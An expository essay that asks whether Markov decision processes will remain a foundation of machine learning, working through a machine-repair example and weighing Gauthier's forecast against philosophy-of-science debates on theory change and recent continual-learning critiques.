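# Will Markov Decision Processes Last? Forecasting the Durability of Machine-Learning Foundations

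## What a Markov decision process is, and what falling out of use would mean

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent, such as a program, a robot or a person maintaining a machine, that acts repeatedly in a world that changes partly by chance and partly in response to the agent's actions. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step. The model dates to work by the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957, and it is the usual starting point of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from rewards.

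In 2018 the researcher Jon Gauthier put MDPs on a list of nine assumptions central to machine learning, and guessed that most of the nine would be obsolete within decades. He called this an intuition and supported it mainly with an analogy from the history of transport. His list, with a gloss on each item, runs as follows:

1. The train/test regime: engineers first train a system, on data or in simulation, and then release it into the world.
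2. Reinforcement learning and discrete-time MDPs, "discrete-time" meaning that the clock moves in separate steps.
3. Stationarity and independent sampling as defaults: the process behind the data stays the same, and each data point is a fresh draw from it.
4. Discrete action spaces: the agent picks from a list of separate actions, as if pressing buttons and never turning a dial.
5. Actions whose effects the designer specifies in advance.
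6. Gradient-based learning: the system improves through many small adjustments to its parameters, each in the direction that helps most locally.
7. Parametric models: the model has a fixed set of adjustable numbers, whose count does not grow with the data.
8. Discrete tasks or objectives: there is some separate, nameable thing that the system optimises.
9. Probabilistic inference as the framework for learning, so that to learn is to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. (Gauthier marked this one as heresy.)

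Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, have since called the first item "train-then-fix". One of their examples is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol with a policy that had stopped changing before the match.

Gauthier's guess can't fairly be judged before about 2038, because "decades" means at least two. "Most" of nine means five or more, so Gauthier could be right about the list even if MDPs remain in use.

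### The parts of the model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a Princeton dissertation, defines the MDP in the standard way, as a tuple (an ordered list) of five things, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward for a transition. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

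For example, a workshop machine might be either Good or Worn, and at each step its operator either runs or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good with probability 0.8, Worn with probability 0.2 |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Good or Worn | Repair | −5 | Good |

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, also interprets the discount factor as meaning that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, which here is one in ten.

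"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A Good machine stays Good with probability 0.8 whether it is new or has just had its fortieth repair. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the state a "sufficient statistic" for the next reward and the next state, meaning that knowing more about the past would not improve the forecast. Whether the assumption holds depends a good deal on how we define the states. If machines wear out faster after many repairs, "Good" and "Worn" don't satisfy it, but states that also include the number of repairs, such as "Good, after three repairs", may.

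A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Ding notes that when the transitions and rewards are Markov and do not change over time, some policy based only on the present state does as well as any other, including those that use the entire past. In a finite MDP, at least one of the best policies is also deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in a given state. With two states and two actions, the machine example has four such policies, and at least one of them must be the best possible.

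To compare them one needs the value function, which is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state under a given policy. Adding up an endless series directly would be tedious. The Bellman equation avoids this, because the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next:

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here *a* is the action that the policy takes in state *s*, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. Consider the policy of running the machine while it is Good and always repairing it when it is Worn. The equation gives two lines:

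V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn)]

V(Worn) = −5 + 0.9 V(Good)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(Good) = 9.1 + 0.882 V(Good), so V(Good) is about 77.1 and V(Worn) about 64.4. If the operator never repairs the machine, V(Worn) = 4 + 0.9 V(Worn), so V(Worn) is 40, and V(Good) falls to about 61.4 because a Good machine eventually becomes Worn. The two remaining policies repair a machine that is already Good and lose 5 a step forever, so V(Good) is −50.

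Repair is therefore much better over the long run, even though its immediate reward is lower (−5 against 4). The formalism is meant for decisions like this, where the long-run comparison reverses the immediate one. The result also depends on how much the operator values future rewards. With a discount factor below roughly 0.68, the operator should let the machine stay Worn.

With four policies one can simply try them all. Larger problems need a second form of the Bellman equation, the optimality equation, which puts the best available action in place of the one the policy dictates:

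V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The values 77.1 and 64.4 satisfy the equation. Running a Worn machine once more and then repairing it would bring 4 + 0.9 × 64.4, or about 62.0, which is less than 64.4. An algorithm called value iteration finds such values by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to every state. If the guess is zero for every state, running the Worn machine has the higher value in the first two rounds, and repairing it has the higher value in the third, 11.1 to 10.8. Ding proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. For the machine, that guarantees values within 0.1 of the true ones after 64 rounds. The proof works for any finite MDP with γ below 1, whatever the states represent, and guarantees like this are a large part of why people like the formalism.

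### Four ways to change the example

The operator so far knows every number in the table. Take the numbers away and the problem becomes one of reinforcement learning, which Murphy describes as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks. The machine is the same and so is the MDP, but the operator has to find out by trial what running and repairing lead to. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and after each step moves it part of the way towards what has just happened:

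Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × (best Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

If all the estimates start at zero and the step size α is 0.1, the first run of a Good machine that stays Good raises Q(Good, run) to 1, and a second such run raises it to 1.99. The estimates gradually approach the right values. According to Ding, they are guaranteed to converge if rewards are bounded, step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and every pair of state and action is visited infinitely many times.

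Suppose instead that the operator's choices have no effect on tomorrow. Each morning a different machine arrives, Good or Worn by chance, and leaves in the evening. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice has no effect on later situations. Murphy treats it as the special case of a Markov decision process in which the next state depends neither on the action nor on the previous state, and gives choosing an advertisement for a web page as a typical use. Repair is never worth it here, because a Worn machine earns 4 if run and costs 5 if repaired, and somebody else gets the benefit of the repair. Nearly everything that made the original problem interesting is gone, including the need for the Bellman equation, because the operator no longer has to consider future rewards when choosing.

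A third change puts the machine behind a casing, which hides its condition, and delays the pay so that the operator can't infer the condition from the takings. After each run, the operator sees only one test part, which a Good machine spoils one time in ten and a Worn machine spoils half the time. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the Markov states still exist but the agent gets only incomplete information about them. The operator has to rely on the probability that the machine is Good. If the machine was certainly Good before a run, the probability that it is still Good afterward is 0.8 before the operator sees the test part. By Bayes' rule, a sound part raises this to about 0.88 and a spoiled one lowers it to about 0.44. Murphy shows that this probability, the belief state, can itself serve as the state of a new MDP, so the old theory still applies. But the new MDP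 has a continuum of states instead of two, and he describes exact solution in general as "wildly intractable".

The last and most radical change is the history process, in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) defines it using a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations, the set H of all finite sequences of action–observation pairs, and an environment that maps any history in H, together with the next action, to probabilities over the next observation. The definition includes no states of the world. For the machine, the chance of wear might depend on every repair it has had, who did them, and a change of alloy at the factory three years ago, and a short label like "Good" need not capture all of this. The agent may still summarize its past and call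 the summary a state, but that state belongs to the agent, and the next observation may depend on history it leaves out. As Behdin and colleagues point out, the definition covers both MDPs and POMDPs. It does not assume that an agent can reset the world or return to where it was.

Murphy remarks in a footnote that the Markov assumption loses no generality, because one can always enlarge the state until it contains the entire past. He is formally right, since the next observation then depends on the state alone, which makes every history process an MDP. But although the value function still exists, the agent can no longer learn it in the ordinary way. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4²⁰ possible records after twenty steps, about 1.1 trillion. In one unbroken life the agent meets each record at most once, because the record keeps getting longer, and Q-learning's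 guarantee requires infinitely many visits to each state.

If the state can be the full history, an MDP can describe anything and can never become obsolete, so predicting that MDPs will last is not very informative. The prediction is useful only if it concerns MDPs whose state is shorter than the full history and recurs often enough for an agent to learn from it.

### Formalism, method, tool

An MDP is a formalism, a mathematical language for stating problems. A method is an algorithm that solves those problems, and a tool is the software or hardware that runs the algorithm. In the workshop, the table of states, actions and rewards belongs to the formalism, value iteration and Q-learning are methods, and the operator's laptop is a tool. One of these can be replaced while the others stay in use. When the operator lost the numbers in the table, value iteration became useless and Q-learning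 replaced it, but the statement of the problem stayed the same.

Abel and colleagues make the first of these distinctions themselves. They warn against offering Q-learning as the standard model of an agent, since it is one instance of how an agent could work, whereas an MDP models a broad family of decision problems. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, a paper on how safety research depends on its assumptions about technology, similarly distinguishes between two sorts of AI paradigm, artefacts and techniques. Gauthier's list groups together a method (gradient-based learning), a working habit (the train/test regime) and a formalism (MDPs), and there is no obvious reason why they should all fall out of use at the same rate. The Lisp machines he mentioned as a warning (computers designed to run the programming language Lisp) were tools, so their disappearance is weaker evidence about MDPs than the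 disappearance of a comparable formalism would be.

### Three senses of "in use"

Calling a formalism "in use" can mean at least three things: people teach and cite it, they use it to state problems and prove results, or it shapes the algorithms of leading systems.

In the first sense, the MDP is still clearly in use. It is Definition 1 in Ding's May 2026 dissertation, and Murphy's December 2025 overview covers it within the first few pages. Even Behdin and colleagues, who want the field to work with history processes, begin by explaining what an MDP is. Their example shows how easy this sense is to satisfy, since critics can keep citing a formalism for a long time and teachers can keep it on the syllabus as history.

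In the second, more demanding sense, the MDP would fall out of use only if it lost its place in the opening definitions and theorems of new papers, perhaps to the history process. Bowling and Elelimy open their paper with the words "Consider a Markov decision process defined by the tuple" because so many background sections in the field start that way. They mean this as a complaint, but it is also evidence, from people who don't favor the MDP, that researchers still used it by default in 2025. Abel and colleagues explain part of the attraction. Researchers who adopt the MDP can use its existing theorems, including one that a best policy exists, and a procedure for finding it.

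The evidence on the third sense is thin and mixed. Bowling and Elelimy name several celebrated systems that embody the traditional foundations, including AlphaGo and DQN, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and reached human-level play on Atari video games. Those systems date from the 2010s. Behdin and colleagues describe a more recent system, Cursor Tab, which completes code, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Its objective is the average of R(s, a), the reward for a single suggestion in a single situation, with no next state or discounted future reward. By Murphy's definitions, it has the form of a contextual bandit.

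Cursor Tab is trained with a policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The theorem behind this method is about MDPs, but Cursor Tab doesn't use the part of the formalism that links today's action to tomorrow's state. It seems fairest to count this as survival for the method but not for the formalism. Cursor Tab is also only one system, and its task suits one-step rewards unusually well. In the ride-matching system that Lyft deployed in 2021, by contrast, each assignment moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. That system keeps updating its estimates of long-run value as it runs, much as the operator with the unknown machine would, and its designers credited it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

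*Scientific Method*, a chapter of an online textbook on the history and philosophy of science, distinguishes between accepting a theory as the best available description, using it as a practical tool, and pursuing it as worth further work. Physicists no longer accept classical mechanics as the best description of nature, yet engineers still use it to design bridges because its equations are simpler. These three stances do not match the three senses above exactly, but they also suggest that "will it last?" may have more than one answer at the same date.

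MDPs could survive in courses and theorems while the leading systems learn in some other way. The reverse is also possible, though easier to overlook. Theorists could move to history processes because they require weaker assumptions, while engineers keep modeling the world as a few recurring states because the programs are short and work well enough.

A successor may contain the MDP as a special case, as the history process does. That alone should not count as survival in the second sense, or nearly any generalisation would qualify. If researchers in 2050 state their problems as history processes and mention MDPs only as the easy case, the MDP will not have survived in that sense, though it may well still have a chapter in the textbook. A POMDP that researchers solve by turning it into an MDP over beliefs is different, because they still use an MDP to find the solution.

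## The view that most current assumptions will be obsolete within decades

Gauthier drew up his list after attending an AI safety workshop arranged by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Much safety research concerns systems somewhat more powerful than today's, including how to specify their rewards or prevent unwanted side effects. These researchers often assume that their solutions will still help when much more powerful systems arrive. Gauthier doubted this, and used a story about horses to argue that engineers might by then be building AI quite differently.

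### Horses, cars and Lisp machines

In the 1890s, over a hundred thousand horses carried New York's passengers and freight. Their manure turned to airborne dust in dry weather, flooded ground-floor flats in wet weather, and always attracted flies that spread typhoid fever. Gauthier sees two options for a planner of the time: restrict horses, which would have stifled the city's growth, or find better ways to remove the waste. He says he would have voted for removing the waste. Instead, the car ended the problem, but it also brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, hazards that Gauthier thinks nobody in the horse era could have foreseen, let alone solved.

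Gauthier argues that machine learning also has a paradigm, whose main assumptions are the nine on his list. They seem unshakable to people who work with them, as the horse must have seemed to a cab driver. If most of them become obsolete within decades, safety work that depends on them may become useless in two ways. The problem it addresses may vanish, as the problem of horse manure did. Gauthier suspects this will happen to the problem of specifying rewards for complex tasks, which he says matters only if many of the assumptions still hold, including at least items 2 to 5. Or the problem may remain while its current solutions stop working. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but stop lights and airbags look nothing like the measures people took against runaway horses.

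The claim about rewards looks too strong. Item 4 on the list is discrete action spaces, but a robot arm that moves continuously still needs somebody to specify what counts as success. Researchers have to check item by item which safety problems depend on which assumptions, as Gauthier asked. He wanted people's bets on safety research to reflect how strong they believed the paradigm to be, and he raised the possibility of spreading those bets over several paradigms. He did not tell anyone to stop doing safety research.

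The horse story leaves open whether the MDP is more like the horse or the cab. Engines replaced horses in cabs and buses, as Gauthier himself says, but the cabs and buses kept running. Like the horse, a particular learning algorithm may be displaced by a better one. The MDP may be closer to the cab, a way of arranging the job that depends little on what does the pulling, in which case it may survive a change of engine. The story is also a single case, which Gauthier chose because it ended in replacement. Steel rails would support the opposite conclusion, since they carried the new electric trolleys and still carry trains.

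Gauthier's other comparison comes from AI itself. He asks what future the developers of expert systems (programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists) and the engineers of Lisp machines would have predicted, and whether they would have mentioned MDPs. Most probably would not have, even though Bellman's work on MDPs dates from 1957 and MDPs went on to outlast Lisp machines. The example therefore supports Gauthier's general point that people inside a paradigm are poor judges of what comes next, but it also counts slightly against his guess about MDPs.

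### How far Gauthier committed himself

Gauthier hedged all of this. He expected any list of doomed assumptions to look silly in hindsight, and he based his intuition about the nine on working in the field and reading about the history of science and technology. He also found it difficult to put a probability on a paradigm shift, because such shifts are by definition hard to imagine beforehand, so his forecast contains no quantities beyond "most" and "decades".

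He used "paradigm" to mean the tools and procedures that engineers use to reach their targets. He did not adopt the better-known sense from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In Kuhn's sense, a paradigm also fixes a field's concepts and its standards for judging theories, so theories from before and after a shift cannot be judged by a common standard. The narrower sense makes the forecast easier to assess, because one can compare the definitions of an MDP and a history process and see exactly which assumption only the MDP makes.

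Four people who read Gauthier's draft objected that safety research might carry over from one paradigm to the next. He accepted this for the most philosophical parts of the field but remained unconvinced about the more technical work, and said the question was still open. That distinction seems about right. The observation that people often reward something other than what they want would still hold if researchers stopped using MDPs, but a proof about which rewards are safe in a finite MDP would need redoing. Two other readers thought safety research might itself bring about the new paradigm, and he allowed that some of it could, such as work on systems that withstand deliberate attacks in the real world.

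He also suggested looking for a firmer basis than intuition in the debate among philosophers of science over the pessimistic induction. This is the argument that because scientists abandoned most of their past theories, they will probably abandon their present ones too.

### Laudan's list and what the induction assumes

The usual evidence is a list by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, named twelve theories that were once successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms, as we now believe, refer to nothing:

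- in astronomy and mechanics, the crystalline spheres that were supposed to carry the planets, and circular inertia
- in chemistry and the study of heat, phlogiston (a substance that burning was thought to release), caloric (heat as a fluid) and an early account of heat as vibration
- in electricity and optics, the effluvia once used to explain static electricity, and two aethers, one for electromagnetism and one for light
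- in medicine and biology, the bodily humours, vital forces, and the spontaneous generation of living things
- in geology, catastrophism, with its universal flood

Some abandoned theories were very successful. The physicist Augustin Fresnel's theory of light relied on the optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. His theory implied that there should be a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow. Experimenters found the spot, even though the prediction sounds absurd.

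Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer to real things, one could find half a dozen whose terms don't. Taken literally, that is six in seven, or 86%. But he introduced the figure with "I daresay" and admitted that a proper test would require sifting through far more of the historical record than he could in the paper. He was attacking scientific realism, the view that successful theories are probably close to the truth, and a dozen good counterexamples weaken that view considerably. Predicting what will happen to present theories, however, requires knowing how common such cases are.

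The forecasting version needs several premises that its users often leave unstated. One is that the listed theories fairly represent past theories, which presupposes some way of counting theories. (Is the modern account of evolution one theory, or does each of its claims count separately?) Another is what the philosopher Mary Hesse called in 1976 the "principle of no privilege", that our own theories are as open to radical change as past theories were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that an argument of this kind makes the evidence for any particular theory irrelevant, since no amount of it would change the conclusion. Mizrahi's *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* adds that the argument requires most past theories to have been abandoned. If only some had been, that would hardly raise the chance that a given present theory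 will be.

The premise that past theories were false is also awkward, because we judge them false by the standard of present ones. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, a paper by the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff, presents the argument as a reductio, which relies on present theories only temporarily. It assumes that most current theories are true. Most past theories were then false, since they differ significantly from current ones. By induction, most current theories are false, which contradicts the assumption. The second step, from "different" to "false", matters a good deal when the subject is formalisms.

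Another objection, from the philosopher Peter Lewis, concerns base rates. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and that all 20 succeed, along with 49 (5%) of the 980 false ones. Then 49 of the 69 successful theories, or 71%, are false, even though success is quite a good test of truth. So a long list of successful theories that turned out to be false may show only that true theories were rare, not that success is a poor test. This helps the realist more than the forecaster, who wants to know whether one particular successful theory is true and still faces a 71% chance that it is false, unless true theories have become more common since.

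### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction, about the limits of theorists' imaginations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, scientists have repeatedly accepted one theory when the evidence supported another at least as well, because nobody thought of the other until later. We should therefore expect that present theories also have rivals nobody has thought of, and that some of these will replace them.

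Stanford's argument is close to Gauthier's point about the planner who couldn't foresee the car, and it doesn't require anyone to find a fault in the present theory. The reply in the encyclopedia is that the argument works only together with the older induction. If theories have kept much of what their predecessors said, the unconceived successor will probably keep much of the present theory too, and its arrival will be less disruptive than the argument implies.

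MDPs already have at least one fully defined alternative, Bowling and Elelimy's history process. Gauthier noted in 2018 that researchers had already questioned many of his nine assumptions in published papers. Unconceived alternatives should also add to the estimate, but it's hard to say how much, since nobody can count them.

### What survived from Fresnel to Maxwell

The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that theories keep their mathematical structure when they are replaced, reviving an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré had put forward in 1900. The standard example is Fresnel's laws, which relate the strength of a reflected ray of light to the strength of the ray that arrives at the boundary between two materials. Fresnel understood light as a motion in the aether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes light as a disturbance in an electromagnetic field, and the same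 laws follow from it.

The simplest case is light striking a sheet of glass head-on. If *n* is the refractive index of the glass (about 1.5), the reflected wave has (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the original amplitude, which is 0.2. Brightness is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the surface reflects about 4% of the light. Physicists get the same result whether or not they believe in the aether.

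Something similar could happen to the Bellman equation. If *h* is the whole history so far, and *hao* is that history with one more action and observation added, then

V(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) × [R(h, a, o) + γ V(hao)]

This equation has the same form as the one for the workshop machine, with histories in place of states. The equation carries over much as Fresnel's laws did, though its main symbol now stands for something different. Q-learning's guarantee does not carry over, because no history ever repeats. This outcome better supports a forecast that the equation would last than a forecast that the MDP would.

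Worrall's claim has met two main objections. Some philosophers say that bare structure tells us almost nothing about the world, since one can find relations that fit a given pattern in any large enough collection of objects. That may be a problem for people who want to know what light is, but it needn't concern anyone calculating reflections. The other objection bears more directly on durability. Eight years before Worrall, Laudan pointed out that physicists kept only some of the laws from the age of the aether. They abandoned general claims about the aether's density and how it interacted with matter once they stopped believing in it. Fresnel's laws are a favourable case, so one can't infer from them that mathematics in general survives a change of theory.

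### Random samples of theories

Moti Mizrahi, another philosopher, thought Laudan had picked the items on his list to make a point. In *The Pessimistic Induction* (2012), Mizrahi argued that the induction is fallacious on any of its usual readings, and he sampled theories at random instead. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post, quotes his procedure. He searched four Oxford reference works for the word "theory", found 124 instances, and used a random number generator to choose 40. He did the same with 40 scientific laws. In 2016 he repeated the exercise with "theoretical posits", the things that theories say exist, drawing 40 from 1,046 entries in three reference works.

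| Sample | Accepted | Abandoned | Debated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 theories | 72% | 15% | 12% |
| 40 theoretical posits | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

Mizrahi reports significantly more survivors than failures among the laws, too. These failure rates are far below Laudan's 86%. Applied naively to Gauthier's nine assumptions, Laudan's rate would predict that seven or eight fall, while the rate in Mizrahi's first sample would predict one or two. At least five must fall for Gauthier to be right.

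The samples are small, as the philosopher Brad Wray pointed out when he called the early ones preliminary. With 6 abandoned theories out of 40, chance alone leaves a plausible range of roughly 7% to 29%, which is still well below "most". The source of the theories is a bigger problem. As the blog post observes, three of the four reference works describe present-day science, and a dictionary of physics has little reason to include theories that physicists have dropped. Mizrahi's partial answer is that the dictionaries do have some entries on discarded ideas, including caloric and phlogiston, but it's unclear whether they include anything like a proportionate number. The post also notes that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence, so some may count as accepted only because they are new.

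Mizrahi's additional evidence is weaker. He took 50 random search results for "posit" and related words from physics articles published between 1983 and 2016, found 42 posits that he classed as current, and compared this with the twelve on Laudan's list. But Laudan's list was never meant to be complete, and recent journals naturally discuss current ideas. The 42 also include the multiverse, which Mizrahi counted as "debated" in his own sample of 40. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach makes a stronger objection, that Laudan's examples all come from the small early fraction of scientific work.

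So far, nobody seems to know what share of successful theories scientists eventually abandon. Laudan probably overestimated it because he looked for failures, and Mizrahi probably underestimated it because he relied on reference works, which are more likely to include theories that have survived.

### From true theories to useful formalisms

Even a reliable figure would apply to theories, which scientists accept because they think them true or nearly true. Researchers adopt a formalism because it is useful, so only some of the induction's premises apply to formalisms.

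Of the argument's premises, the one about falsity fails most clearly, because an MDP is a definition and so can't be false. The theorem that value iteration converges in a finite MDP with γ below 1 will still be correct in 2100. But someone can be wrong to claim that a particular problem has a short state that makes the future independent of the past. Two theories that contradict each other can't both be true, but MDPs and history processes differ without either being wrong, so Ruhmkorff's second step has no counterpart here.

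Falsity would not settle whether MDPs will last, because people keep teaching and using false theories. Laudan himself mentions Newtonian mechanics, thermodynamics and wave optics as theories that we believe are false but that are still highly successful. The philosopher Timothy Lyons later listed thirteen successful theories that he regarded as false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints his list. It includes Newtonian mechanics, Fermat's principle of least time, Mendeleev's periodic law and Dirac's equation for the electron, all of which students still learn and scientists still use.

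So far this favours the MDP. But no later evidence should dislodge a true theory, whereas people will drop a good tool as soon as a cheaper or better one turns up, as they did with the horse. For this reason Gauthier's analogy fits MDPs better than Laudan's list does. Stanford's argument also transfers fairly well. An unconceived rival to a physical theory has to match all the evidence for the old one, while a rival to the MDP would only have to be more convenient for the problems people care about at the time.

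Philosophers of science offer little support for the "within decades" part of this view. Laudan's list and Mizrahi's samples record whether scientists abandoned something, but not how quickly. William Newton-Smith was one of the few to give a time limit. In 1981 he stated the pessimistic induction as the claim that any theory will be found false within, say, 200 years. That limit was only illustrative, but applied to MDPs it would run out in 2157.

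Gauthier was looking for central assumptions that might change, and he had heard reasonable researchers question all nine that he listed. Linear algebra is at least as basic to machine learning as MDPs are, but it isn't on the list, presumably because nobody at the workshop doubted it. This selection makes it more likely that most of the nine will become obsolete, but even if they do, we should not conclude that most of the foundations of machine learning were short-lived. The MDP's inclusion shows that some serious people already doubted it by 2018, and how much weight their doubts deserve depends on how good their reasons were.

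## The view that the Markov decision process is the wrong model for agents that keep learning

Since 2018, researchers have explained in much more detail why they doubt the MDP. Most of these critics study continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and never finishes training. They argue that the MDP and the habits that have grown up around it suit agents that learn a task and then stop learning, though they don't claim that MDPs are useless.

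Bowling and Elelimy argue for this view most directly. Their 2025 paper, which proposes working with history processes, began as a short piece. A later, longer version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, with David Szepesvari and Martha White as co-authors, adds proofs, an experiment and a reply to one more objection. Bowling has worked within the old approach himself, and the paper's list of its successes includes his program DeepStack, which beat professional poker players.

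### Four foundations that support one another

Bowling and Elelimy find four commitments behind most research in the field:

1. The right formalism is the MDP, usually with extra assumptions, for instance that the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. Learning should produce a finished product, such as an optimal policy or value function.
3. The right measure of an agent is its expected sum of rewards.
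4. Benchmarks should come in episodes, so that the world resets after each attempt.

Each commitment makes the others look natural. Learning an optimal policy and then stopping is a sensible goal only if such a policy exists and the agent can find it. The MDP guarantees that it exists, and the extra assumptions let the agent find it. Researchers estimate an expected sum of rewards by averaging over many fresh attempts, which requires resets, and episodic benchmarks provide them. In Go, for instance, an agent can return to an earlier position by starting a new game and replaying the moves. A researcher who gives up only the MDP will still have to report scores on benchmarks that reset, and those scores favour agents that find a good policy and keep it.

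This seems to explain why the MDP is so entrenched. It is also a reason to expect the MDP to stay, because replacing four habits together is harder than replacing one.

Continual learning conflicts with all four. If an agent should never stop learning, no fixed policy within its reach can make further learning pointless. The real world also doesn't reset. A researcher could try to avoid resets by measuring average reward over one long life, but that works only if the agent can recover from whatever happens to it. Otherwise, a high average may only reflect luck in where the agent ended up.

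Bowling and Elelimy object to the assumptions about environments that accompany formalisms such as MDPs, rather than to MDPs specifically, so switching to a POMDP doesn't by itself meet their objection. A POMDP hides the states from the agent, but the states still follow fixed rules, and researchers usually still assume that the agent can get back to them. Putting the workshop machine behind a casing makes its condition harder to judge, but the operator can always restore it to Good. If the workshop can burn down, the operator can't always restore the machine, whether or not it has a casing.

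The reply also narrows the criticism. The definition of an MDP does not require that the agent be able to return to earlier states, and one can model the fire by adding a state called Burnt that the agent cannot leave. The objection about resets therefore applies to assumptions that researchers could drop while keeping the MDP. The definition is still open to the objection that an agent in a complicated world may never have a state that is both short enough to recur and complete enough to satisfy the Markov property.

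Abel and colleagues had already criticised the second commitment in 2024, as one of their three dogmas. They call it "learning as finding a solution" and want researchers to study learning as endless adaptation as well. Another dogma is the field's habit of modelling environments in great detail while leaving the agent undefined, and the third concerns rewards. They criticise the MDP itself much less, and keep it as one of several "important special cases". They want a standard model of the agent to go alongside it, and they don't offer a replacement for the MDP as a model of the environment.

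### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

Bowling and Elelimy propose a substitute for each foundation. They replace the MDP with the history process and the finished policy with behaviour, so there is no separate test phase. The agent trains on all its experience so far and is tested on all that follows. After each step, a learning rule chooses which policy to apply to the agent's summary of its history. They also call for benchmarks without resets or an obvious Markov state, but leave their design to others.

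Bowling and Elelimy's new measure is hindsight rationality. The idea comes from research on strategic games that players can repeat, including *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2021). *The Partially Observable History Process* (2021) suggested it as an objective for continual learning, provided that someone could define it for a single lifetime, which Bowling and Elelimy have done.

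It starts from a deviation, a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "repair the machine whenever it is Worn, whatever you would otherwise have done". At each step, one takes the history the agent has actually reached and compares two expected returns from there on, one with the deviation and one without. The deviation regret is the average difference:

ρ(φ) = (1/T) × Σ { E[Gₜ | φ, hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | no deviation, hₜ₋₁] }, summed over t = 1, …, T

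Here φ is the deviation, hₜ₋₁ is the history before step t, and Gₜ is the discounted reward Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + … over a fixed number of steps. Discounting restarts at each t, so late situations count as much as early ones.

Suppose the workshop operator never repairs the machine, and finds it Good on four of the first ten steps and Worn on six. With γ at 0.9 and no limit on how far ahead to look, the values from the original example apply. From a Good machine, the expected return is 77.1 with the deviation and 61.4 without it, a difference of 15.7. From a Worn machine, it is 64.4 with the deviation and 40 without it, a difference of 24.4. The deviation regret is therefore

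(4 × 15.7 + 6 × 24.4) / 10 ≈ 20.9

The machine stays Worn from then on, so the regret climbs towards 24.4. An operator who learns to repair Worn machines adds nothing more to the total, so the average falls towards zero. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret goes to zero for every deviation in the set, whatever the environment. If the set contains every fixed policy the agent could use, a hindsight rational agent does as well as the best of them, averaged over the situations it has met. The definition does not require the world to be stationary or to reset.

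Bowling and Elelimy consider three objections in the short version of the paper. One is that nobody can know what would have happened under the deviation. They answer that an agent can estimate it if its behaviour is random enough. If the operator repairs a Worn machine one time in ten, each repair can count ten times in the estimate. The longer version proves that such estimates converge on the true regret, provided the agent always takes every action with at least some minimum probability. This answers the objection in principle, but it means the agent must occasionally do things it has good reason to avoid. The weights also multiply from step to step. With a minimum probability of one in ten, a window of twenty steps can produce a weight of 10²⁰, and estimates that depend on such large weights are of little use without a great deal of data.

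Another objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation from the start would have met different situations. An operator who always repaired Worn machines would hardly ever have faced a machine that had been Worn for weeks. Deviation regret is designed to ignore this. Bowling and Elelimy defend the choice with a world of two states, in which staying put gives a reward of 1 a step in state 1 and 2 a step in state 2, switching gives −10, and the discount factor γ is ½. An agent that starts in state 2 and stays there earns a discounted total of 4. But the agent doesn't know the reward in state 1, so it goes there to find out. Staying in state 1 is now worth 2, while going back is worth −10 + ½ × 4 = −8, so it should stay. Policy regret, an older measure, would still compare it with an agent that never left state 2. Deviation regret compares it only with what it could do from state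 1, where staying is the best option. This result depends on γ, and above 11/12 the agent should go back.

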